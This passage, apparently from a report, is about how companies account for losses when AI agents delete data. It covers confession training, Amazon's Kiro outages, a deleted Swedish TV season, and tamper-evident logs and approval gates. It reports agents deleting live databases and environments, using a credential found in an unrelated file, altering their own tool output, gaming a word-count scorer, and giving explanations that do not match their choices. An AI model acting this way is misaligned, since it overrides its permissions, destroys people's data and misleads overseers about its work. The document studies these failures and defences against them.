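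NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is how much the explanation improves predictors' accuracy, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, NSG is 0.1/0.3, or 33 per cent.

Over 7,000 pairs of cases, NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent depending on the model, so every model's explanations helped on average. Some of the shortfall comes from randomness, because no one can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. But randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models the researchers checked.

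The researchers tested whether the models had special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family, the largest drop, and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for the Gemma 3 family. The models therefore seem to have some self-knowledge, but an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what is useful in the PocketOS confession may also be something an outsider could have written.

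In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving it into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle, so its choices depended on who would die.

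Mayne and colleagues note that average results are little guide to the worst cases, and that the models had no clear incentive to misreport in these tests. An agent explaining a harmful deletion may have one.

Still, an investigator could use the same idea to test a stated cause. Suppose the storage agent says it deleted the sensor archive because nobody had opened it for three years. The developer could rebuild the situation in a simulation, change the record to show that an engineer opened the archive last week, and run the same model 50 times from just before the deletion. If it still deletes the archive in most runs, the explanation was probably wrong. For PocketOS, the equivalent change would be a note stating that the volume held live data. If the agent usually stopped after reading the note, that would support its claim that it had guessed. The test needs the full conversation, which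 the company would have to save, and the same version of the model, which the developer would have to keep available.

### Training a model to confess

Another approach is to make self-reports more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a second text after its answer, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

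Developers normally score an answer on many qualities, so a model may learn to hide a shortcut that would lower its score. OpenAI scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats in its answer can therefore keep whatever reward the cheating earned and get a separate reward for admitting it.

The model might learn to fool whoever scores the confession. Barak and colleagues, who work on the method at OpenAI, expect honesty to be easier. Suppose that an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing, while a fake one has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the scorer. The model will learn to fake it. If it then denies cheating, it may again have a 50 per cent chance of fooling the scorer. But it can easily point to the line of code that cheats, and if the scorer accepts such an admission more than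 half of the time, admitting it is more likely to be rewarded than denying it.

OpenAI tested this with a scorer that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The scorer became worse at catching these false counts as training continued. The same scorer also graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

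OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess. The model would therefore have failed to confess 8.8 per cent of its violations if it broke instructions in half of its responses, and 44 per cent if it did so in a tenth of them.

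The training does not seem to have taught the model to confess regardless of what it had done. In a later, somewhat improved version, Barak and colleagues found that training changed little when the model had behaved well and made it more likely to admit a failure when it had behaved badly. This offers some reassurance about false confessions, although the model was answering a standard request, not an accusation.

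The method works less well when the model does not know it made a mistake. OpenAI reports that almost all missed violations came from genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. The storage agent could easily be in this position. If it had been told to clear old folders and thought the recordings were junk, it could honestly say in its confession that it had fully complied. The confession would be accurate, but the manufacturer would still not know it had lost the chance to train a fault detector.

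Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might honestly answer the questions people ask and still not raise the ones they did not think of. An operator could add a question about what the company can no longer do because of the agent's actions. Training a model to answer that question well would be harder than training it to admit a false word count. Barak and colleagues expect confessions to work partly because a scorer can easily check a fault that the model has pointed out. To score a list of lost options, the scorer would have to identify what the list leaves out.

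## How companies and injured parties account for a loss, and how to test what they say

An agent's report on a deletion usually stays inside the company. Customers, insurers and journalists instead get a statement that several people have written and edited, often for good reasons.

### How a company's account takes shape

The engineer who dealt with the problem typically writes the first draft, and then a manager, a lawyer and someone from communications change it. Suppose the engineer at the storage operator writes: "The agent deleted the sensor folder at 14:10. Nobody had checked whether the manufacturer needed it. The recordings might have helped to predict faults."

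The lawyer cuts the second sentence because it admits carelessness, and the third because the engineer is guessing. The communications manager changes "the sensor folder" to "some unused data", since nobody had opened the folder for years. The final version reads, "An automated process removed some unused data at 14:10." Nothing in it is false and each change was defensible, but together they removed the only mention of a possible use for the data.

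Nobody in this example intended to lower u or g. Reviewers tend to keep what they can confirm from a log and cut what is speculative, which nearly always includes the value of a lost option.

Most internal accounts never become public. Amazon says it reviews operational incidents regardless of their effect on customers, but The Stack found that only about one a year leads to a full public post-mortem.

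Several parties can also share responsibility for a loss. If an agent deletes something it should have kept, the developer built an agent that chose to delete, the operator gave it permission, and a user gave the instruction. The data might have survived if any one of them had acted differently, so each can truthfully say that another could have prevented the loss. In the PocketOS deletion, the model, the coding tool, the misplaced token and the cloud provider's interface belonged to four different companies. People can argue about fault for weeks in such a case without working out what the principal lost.

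### The Amazon outages

Amazon develops AI coding tools, uses them and sells them, so it can choose which of these roles to blame when something goes wrong.

A tool customers use to track their spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter and reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

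In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, but said it did so to learn from the event, not because the impact was large. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

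Another spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

According to Gizmodo, Amazon also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but an agent did. Both statements can be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often engineers and agents would each make this choice. If engineers with those permissions would delete the environment in one repair out of 1,000, and agents in one out of 50, the permissions would be a fault either way, but using an agent would make the outage 20 times as likely. These rates are invented, and the real ones can't be determined from a single incident.

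The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. Amazon gave no data that would let outsiders check.

Blaming the engineer's settings suits a company that sells the agent. GeekWire points out that stories about AI-caused outages are particularly unwelcome for Amazon because it is such a company. The settings may still have been the main problem.

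A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site and app, one of which kept customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the problems. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning the damage spread widely, and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics. It also listed new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards as a contributing factor.

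Someone then reportedly removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) attributes this to CNBC. Roytburg writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) that the Financial Times saw both versions of the document.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that did, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It added that AWS was not involved, that the meeting was a routine weekly review, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

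Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. The Financial Times had reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who called the meeting, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. According to Roytburg, CNBC reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

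The error began with an AI tool's bad advice, so "unrelated to AI" seems too strong. An engineer who had read the wiki directly might have made the same mistake, or might have noticed that the page was out of date.

The edit to the briefing note does not establish why someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes. A manager may have found it embarrassing. But if Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI tools, calling such changes part of a trend was misleading, and removing the phrase was a correction. A lawyer who feared a leak might also have cut it without any opinion on whether it was true. The original wording does not establish the cause of the outages either, since its author wrote it before the meeting at which the teams were to discuss the causes.

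An outsider would learn more from a list of the incidents in the "trend" that shows which ones followed an AI-assisted change. With that list, they could determine whether the deleted phrase was accurate without knowing what the editor was thinking.

### The deleted television season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on 22 November. Anonymous sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere until 2027.

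The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* gives the order of the statements. A spokesman for the show first said that Mastiff had reported a technical failure, and TV4 said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment and referred questions to TV4. Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, then denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. TV4 later announced that it had investigated and blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. The press reports do not name an agent or its developer, or quote any response from a vendor.

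The changing explanation may simply reflect what TV4 learned as it investigated. A deletion can also involve human error, a failed backup and an AI tool at once, for example if an employee gives a tool the wrong instruction. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that Lindqvist did not rule out that AI was involved. TV4's final statement ruled out AI as the cause, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that the broadcaster has kept the details of its investigation private.

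Nobody claimed that the edit was worthless, and that would have been hard to argue. The season had a broadcast date, so u was close to 1. The value of g is more open to dispute. The raw footage survived, so the loss is the cost of editing it again plus the harm from the delay. Together these are much less than the value of the whole season.

Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. That figure measures the work that went into the first edit. Editing the season again may be quicker if the editors remember their decisions, or more expensive if they have moved on to other jobs.

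### Disputes about fault

No developer or operator appears to have publicly claimed that an option its agent closed was worthless, unwanted or out of reach. Amazon came closest when it called the December outage "extremely limited", but that outage was temporary, and customers could see their costs again afterwards.

Public disputes have mostly been about fault rather than the value of what was lost. Some operators admit fault. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed a database with years of course data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks. He later recovered the data with help from AWS.

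This pattern is weak evidence about what people say in private. Journalists mostly report deletions of things that were obviously valuable, and a company that publicly called its customer's data worthless would annoy other customers. An operator is more likely to argue in a letter to an insurer or a negotiation over compensation that nothing was lost. Documented examples are missing, so for now the case for expecting such arguments rests mainly on psychology, experiments with models and the incentives involved.

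### How injured parties and critics inflate a loss

People on the other side make mistakes too. Tech Brew wrote that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours", although the outage affected only one cost-tracking tool in one region. Critics can also be too quick to infer that a company feels guilty. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, wrote that Amazon's communications had moved from "informing" to "coping". That comment describes their tone and isn't evidence of what caused the outages.

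An injured party can overstate the loss as easily as an operator can understate it. If the manufacturer says the sensor recordings were certainly readable and that it would certainly have trained a fault detector, r and u are both 1 and the formula gives a loss of $200,000, more than eight times the original $24,000.

Hindsight can make such a claim feel honest. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a chance of about 34 per cent on average. Those told that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they also tended to give a higher chance to the outcome they had been told. In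 a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still overestimated the outcome they had been told.

If several of the manufacturer's machines break down after the deletion, an engineer may sincerely believe that everyone knew the recordings would be needed. If this belief doubles the engineer's estimate of what u was on the day of the deletion, from 0.15 to 0.30, the agent will appear to have risked $48,000 instead of $24,000.

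Outcome bias is the related error of judging a decision by how it turned out, even when you know what the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a doctor operated on a man with a heart condition although 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision more favourably if the man survived than if he died. Both versions gave the same risk, so the difference is hard to explain by a changed view of the danger.

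The same bias can protect a careless operator. Suppose two operators let their agents delete old folders without checking what is in them. One agent deletes a folder of static and the other deletes the sensor archive. People will probably criticise only the second operator, although both took the same risk.

People also read evidence differently once they know which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The participants took the roles of motorcyclist and driver and bargained over real money. If they could not agree, both paid costs and a judge's figure decided the case. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards.

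Both people in a pair had the same file, so private information can't explain their disagreement. The result fits Kunda's finding that accountability helps only if people expect it before they see the evidence. The stakes were small compared with those of a real lawsuit, and companies have lawyers who may restrain them or make things worse. Still, an engineer at the manufacturer and one at the operator could read the same list of deleted files and honestly value the archive very differently.

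### Why a motive does not make a claim false

An operator who might have to pay compensation has a reason to call the archive worthless whether or not it was. That motive makes the operator's statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the archive was valuable.

Suppose that 70 per cent of folders like this one are worthless, and that operators call a folder worthless 95 per cent of the time when it is and 90 per cent of the time when it is valuable. An operator's statement that the folder was worthless should then raise an investigator's estimate of the probability that it was from 70 per cent to only about 71 per cent. The investigator can almost ignore the statement, but should then keep the estimate at 70 per cent rather than assume the folder was valuable.

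On the same invented figures, an admission is much more informative. If the operator says the folder was valuable, the probability that it was rises from 30 to about 46 per cent. It stays below half because most folders in this example are worthless and operators sometimes admit to losses that did not happen.

The same reasoning applies to the manufacturer, which wants a large payment. If it would claim $200,000 whatever the archive was worth, the claim is little evidence that the archive was worth that much, and no evidence that it was worthless.

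### Tests that an outsider can apply

An outsider can check how someone arrived at their account, but can rarely find out what that person wanted to believe. Four questions help with this check, and they apply to injured parties as well as operators.

*Does the claim match records made before the deletion?* Inventories, price quotations, insurance policies and instructions to keep or delete files show how people treated the archive when they had no loss to explain. A lack of such records proves little, especially if nobody had named the option. A value of zero in the manufacturer's accounts is also weak evidence that the archive was worthless, because accounting rules generally don't let a company list data it produced itself as an asset.

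*Would the speaker accept the claim from a rival?* Suppose a supplier's agent erased the storage operator's own old backups, and the supplier replied that nobody had opened them for three years. If the operator would reject this excuse, it should not rely on it. People can answer a hypothetical question however it suits them, so a real case is a better test, such as a claim the operator once made against a supplier. The same question can be asked of Amazon's defence. Would Amazon be satisfied if a competitor's agent interrupted one of Amazon's systems and the competitor replied that any developer tool could have done the same?

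One test is whether a speaker keeps the same conclusion after an earlier excuse for it fails. This is close to Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first test, which catches speakers who change their reasons but not their estimate. A new reason is more credible if the evidence for it turned up before the old reason failed.

An investigator should ask the speaker what evidence would change the claim before looking for that evidence, so that the speaker cannot dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards. For example, Amazon says that it has seen no compelling evidence that AI tools cause more incidents. It could say what comparison would persuade it, such as the number of incidents per 1,000 changes with and without AI tools, for changes of similar difficulty.

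Two operators could each put the loss of the sensor archive at $1,200. The first says that an engineer sampled the recordings a year earlier, found most of the sensors badly placed and got a quote of $30,000 for new recordings. This operator uses r = 0.8, u = 0.05 and g = $30,000. The second says that the folder held "legacy data with no business value", and gives r = 0.4, u = 0.05 and g = $60,000 when someone asks for figures.

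| Question | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match earlier records? | The engineer's report and the quotation both date from the previous year | An inventory from the previous spring marks the folder "keep" |
| Would it accept this from a rival? | It valued its own lost test data in the same way when it made a claim against a supplier | It once demanded the full cost of recreating files that none of its staff had opened |
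| What happens when a reason fails? | New recordings turn out to cost $90,000, and it raises the loss to $3,600 | The disk turns out to have been sound, and it finds a new objection but keeps the loss at $1,200 |
| What would change its mind? | A project plan that relied on the old recordings | It cannot think of anything |

The first account is sound but could still be wrong, because the engineer may have sampled an unusually bad month. An investigator should ask how many recordings the sample included. The second account is unsound, even if $1,200 happens to be the right figure. An investigator should set that estimate aside and make a new one using the surviving file list, similar folders and information from people who knew the recordings.

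These tests can also mislead. A small company may have no inventory because nobody had time to write one, and a dishonest operator who expects the questions can prepare convincing answers. Records made before the deletion are the hardest evidence to fake, provided the operator could not have altered them afterwards.

The manufacturer's claim for $200,000 is also weak. The manufacturer has no earlier record of a plan to train a detector, so nothing supports setting u to 1. It probably wouldn't pay a customer the full value of every project the customer thought of after losing data. If the $200,000 is a real estimate, the manufacturer should reduce it after seeing the first operator's engineering report.

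## Writing down the options and their value before the agent acts

When a useful record exists from before a deletion, it is mostly by luck, because someone happened to write an inventory or ask for a quotation. A company could instead make such a record deliberately whenever an agent is about to do something irreversible. Scientists have a similar practice called pre-registration, in which they file a dated, fixed plan before seeing any results, stating what they will measure and how they will judge it.

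Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing the test after seeing the results. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 12 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by luck. If the researchers name one outcome beforehand, the drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work, but this rises to 46 per cent if they can pick the best of the 12 afterwards. They may do this innocently, since someone who sees that strokes went down can easily come to believe that the trial was always about strokes.

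People who explain a lost option have the same kind of freedom. After the deletion, they can choose which uses of the archive to count, which baseline to compare with, and which of r, u and g to argue about.

### What happened when researchers registered their plans

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8 per cent). All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

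Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers could have presented that measure as the main outcome, the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design cannot show whether registration caused the fall. Because every later trial registered, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. They found that researchers compared treatments with placebos about equally often in both periods, which counts against placebo use as the explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The timing of registration also complicates a causal claim. Twelve of the registered trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created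 the registry, so some of them must have registered when they were well under way.

The gap is just as wide in psychology. Some journals publish registered reports, which means they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles. The results supported it in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary articles.

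But researchers may choose this format for ideas they already doubt. The format also both fixes the plan and guarantees publication, so part of the gap could come from failed studies that an ordinary journal would never have printed. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible factor, and the comparison can't support much more than that.

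Registering a plan does not ensure that people follow it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against the plans the researchers had filed. They accepted any change the researchers had openly declared, but 58 of the trials still had discrepancies that needed correcting. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of these letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

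Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any particular change was misleading, and some were probably harmless. Their finding that checking took between one and seven hours per trial is more useful to a company that wants to register an agent's actions, because a record will restrain very little if nobody compares it with the later account.

### A record for an irreversible action

In the equivalent for an agent, the software would hold back any irreversible action the agent proposes until someone completes a short record. The record for the sensor archive might have looked like the one below, which uses invented details.

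| Entry | Sensor archive |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed act | Delete the sensor folder (4 terabytes, no other copy) to save $30,000 in storage fees. A trial run removes this folder and nothing else |
| 2. Options known to close | Checking a customer's complaint about a part against the recordings |
| 3. Ranges for each option | r: 0.6 to 0.9, best guess 0.8. u: 0.02 to 0.10, best guess 0.05. g: $5,000 to $40,000, best guess $20,000 |
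| 4. Baseline | What careful storage clearing would have left, counted from the agent's first step in the task |
| 5. Who values a loss, and how | An engineer both companies accept, who keeps to the ranges unless someone produces new evidence |
| 6. Time stamp | 3 March, 09:00. No deletion before 10 March. The manufacturer receives a copy at once |
| 7. Amendments | None yet. Later entries carry their own date and reason, and the old text stays visible |

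Multiplying the best guesses gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $800. Multiplying the low ends gives $60 and multiplying the high ends gives $3,600, but that range exaggerates the uncertainty. If each factor has a one-in-ten chance of being below its range, and the errors are unrelated, all three will be below their ranges in only one case in 1,000.

Entry 4 stops an operator from starting the comparison after the agent has removed the key. Entry 7 lets people change a plan if they do so openly, which is the rule Goldacre and colleagues applied to trials. They added two outcomes to their own study after it had finished, and declared both.

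Entry 1 includes a trial run because an agent can be wrong about what its command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Caper that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. A separate model then reviews what changed and decides whether to keep the result or undo it. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 "safe twins" with the same command and no hidden harm.

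| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented about as much harm as observation did, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless commands. A company would soon turn off an approver that blocked three in five harmless deletions. However, Caper's sealed copy has no network connection, so it would have reported the PocketOS deletion, which took place at an outside cloud provider, as an attempted connection, without listing what would be deleted.

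### The option that nobody listed

The record for the archive is careful, honest and dated, but it leaves out the fault detector. It estimates the loss from deletion at $800 and the savings at $30,000, so the deletion goes ahead. Later, an engineer thinks of the detector and someone else thinks of the warranty claim, and the estimated loss from those two uses alone is $32,000. The operator can now point to the $800 estimate in a record written before there was anything to excuse.

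A list made beforehand can therefore strengthen the excuse. At the least, the record should state that a use's absence from the list is not evidence that it was worthless. There are also four ways to allow for unnamed options in advance, though none is complete.

The company can register a method for valuing any use that someone names later. For example, the valuer might estimate r and u from similar folders, and g by asking two suppliers what a substitute would cost. This works even if nobody foresaw the fault detector. However, each dispute requires paying for a valuation, and whoever writes the method can bias it by counting rarely used folders as similar. The record should therefore name the comparison folders.

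*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a strict version of this approach, called Recourse. Before the agent acts, its operator registers the permitted action, how to repair its effects, the kinds of loss covered and a payout formula, and deposits money to cover claims. For a database, the payout depends on the number of rows lost and the length of the outage, up to a limit of $1,000.

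In one set of simulated runs, repairs alone left 5,000 units of harm uncompensated, while Recourse left 2,470. Payouts account for 1,198 units of the difference, and the other 1,332 came from letting fewer risky actions run. An ordinary escrow account with the same formula did equally well, so the blockchain that Recourse runs on did not reduce the loss. The blockchain is there so that the parties don't have to trust whoever holds the money. The scheme also depends on someone challenging inflated claims. When nobody did, uncompensated harm rose to about five times its normal level.

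A payout per row is easy to calculate, but it doesn't depend on what the rows were for. The designers exclude harms that nobody can bound in advance, such as leaked data. The value of an unnamed option is also hard to bound in advance.

**Reserving an allowance.** Once a folder is deleted, nobody finds out what people would have used it for. A company could estimate the average value of these unforeseen uses by keeping a random sample of the folders it would otherwise delete. Suppose the manufacturer's agents mark 2,000 old folders for deletion, and the manufacturer keeps 200 of them, chosen at random, for three years. If staff use six of these for purposes that no record had listed, and gain an average of $50,000 each time, the gain averages $1,500 per folder kept. The company can then add $1,500 to the estimate for every similar folder as an allowance for unforeseen uses.

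The allowance can only be right on average. It would be far too small for the sensor archive and too large for nearly everything else. The average is also unstable, because a single use worth $1 million among the 200 would add $5,000 to it. The average will be too low if staff don't know that the folders still exist. An operator can exploit the scheme by filing valuable recordings in a class with a small allowance, or by treating $1,500 as the price of not looking inside.

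Two engineers can roughly estimate how many uses for the recordings they have both missed if each spends an hour listing possible uses without talking to the other. Suppose one lists eight uses and the other lists six, with four in common. The second engineer found half of the first one's uses, so the six are probably about half of all the uses, which suggests 12 in total. Together they found ten, so perhaps two are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both engineers will tend to think of the obvious uses. Two copies of one language model would probably miss even more of the same uses.

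The search costs a few hundred dollars in wages. An operator who wants a short list can pick people who know nothing about machines and show them only the folder's name. If the engineers are paid for each idea, they will pad the list, and the one valuable use may go unnoticed among 40 silly ones.

The record can also settle in advance who bears the doubt if the evidence is gone. Courts have presumptions about missing things, but a contract can be more specific. For example, it could set g at the top of a wide range agreed for machine data if the operator kept nothing, and let a valuer work from the evidence if the operator kept a random 1 per cent of the recordings. For the archive, that sample is 40 gigabytes, which costs very little to store. It makes sense to give the operator this incentive because the operator can most easily preserve a sample.

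A rule like this can make operators charge more or hoard data. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to keep quiet about a forgotten copy in someone's desk drawer, since the copy might show that the recordings were poor.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system with such a rule. A company that provides an agent registers promises, for example that the agent will delete nothing without permission, and sets aside money for payouts. If a user makes a claim and the company fails to produce an unaltered log within three days, the user wins.

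When the log is available, software checks it against the promise. Across three sets of test tasks, the software caught at least one violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8 per cent after the researchers made agents record permissions in a fixed format. It raised false alarms in about 7 per cent of runs without violations. Detection rates varied widely. With the original logs, the software caught over 90 per cent of runs in which an attacker had hijacked the agent, but under 20 per cent of those in which a customer-service agent broke its employer's rules. For two of the three sets, the answers treated as correct came from a vote among three language models. The vote matched human reviewers on 51 of 60 runs.

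Hua and colleagues do not address how large a payout should be, which is the main question when an archive is lost. They point out that a dishonest provider could provoke violations in its own sessions and claim the reserve before real customers do.

### Who writes the record

An agent's reasoning can become slanted before it acts, so an agent that has already decided to delete a folder is a poor choice to estimate its value. The same agent also should not write both the record of options and the final report, because reports can drift toward what was planned, and agreement between the two would then prove little.

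The surrounding software can fill in the command, the target and the result of the trial run. For u and g, the company can ask an engineer who might use the recordings, or a model in a new conversation that does not know which decision the agent prefers. It also helps to record the alternatives the agent rejected, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging rejected plans. If the agent had considered and rejected cheaper storage, the log would show that the loss was avoidable.

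People can also have a motive to underestimate u before the agent acts. A manager who needs the space will want a low u on 3 March as much as on 11 March, and a time stamp doesn't change that. The folders held back at random provide a check on the estimates. If a manager's records put u at 0.01 on average, and staff later use 4 per cent of the folders held back, the estimates were about four times too low. This check needs many folders, because one unexpected use proves nothing about the person who wrote the record.

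### Keeping the record fixed

Agents sometimes interfere with their own records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation found that agents had altered their tools' output in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed. An operator may also be tempted to improve an estimate after the agent has acted.

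*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that makes such changes visible. Each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. After every 100 entries or so, the software publishes another code on a public blockchain, where the operator cannot replace it. In simulated logs of 10,000 entries, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering the researchers tried. It was also the only version that caught an operator keeping two complete logs. An operator could otherwise record a high estimate in one log and a low estimate in the other, then show whichever suited. The cost was about $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap blockchain.

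The log keeps whatever people enter, including a u of 0.001 entered dishonestly, and it does not show actions that never reached the recorder. An operator could also enter two estimates in the same log and disclose only one, so the manufacturer should receive each record as soon as it is created.

A record is also useless if the agent can act without one, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose in *Guarded Commits* that a separate program should hold the only credential for the irreversible step and refuse to act unless it finds an approval for that exact item under the current rules. Their replay of 271,035 past decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance shows that software can build and check such records, but not that people make better decisions with them.

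No published study appears to have tested whether estimating the value of an agent's options before it acts leads to a fairer account of the loss afterwards. The proposal closest in name, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), covers research on agents, not the agents' own actions.

### Which actions justify the effort

Few actions deserve a full record, because people who see a form for every command will stop reading the forms. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, though many of those requests were no doubt fine.

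The classes that Waghmare and Sufi define offer a sensible way to decide which actions need a record. Reading a file or editing a saved one (R0 and R1) needs none. For actions with a known, affordable remedy (R2), the software could log the remedy and its price automatically. Only actions that are hard or impossible to reverse (R3 and R4) would need the full record.

Even in these cases, a record is worth making only if the stakes are large enough. Suppose a record costs $500 in staff time. In the earlier example, keeping the archive for a year and testing it was worth $16,000 more on average than deleting it at once, so the record would pay for itself if it led the company to wait in more than about 3 per cent of such cases. If waiting were worth only $1,000 more, the record would have to do so in more than half of them.

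The agent should not decide which class an action belongs to. The agent that reportedly deleted a developer's live files through Windows junctions was clearing up a test copy, so it probably would have seen no need for a record. A trial run in a sealed copy might have caught the deletion if that copy included the folders the junctions pointed to.

Making an action reversible often costs less than valuing what it would destroy. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that copies the affected files or data before any destructive step. For the manufacturer, though, keeping the sensor archive for another year would have cost $5,000 in lost savings, ten times the cost of the written record. But a copy also keeps the data available for the fault detector, the warranty claim and every use nobody has thought of, which a list cannot do. The copy has to be stored where the agent cannot reach it, unlike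 PocketOS's everyday backups. A copy cannot undo a sent email or a completed payment, so the company still has to write down what it could lose before the agent takes those actions.

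## Having independent reviewers judge the loss

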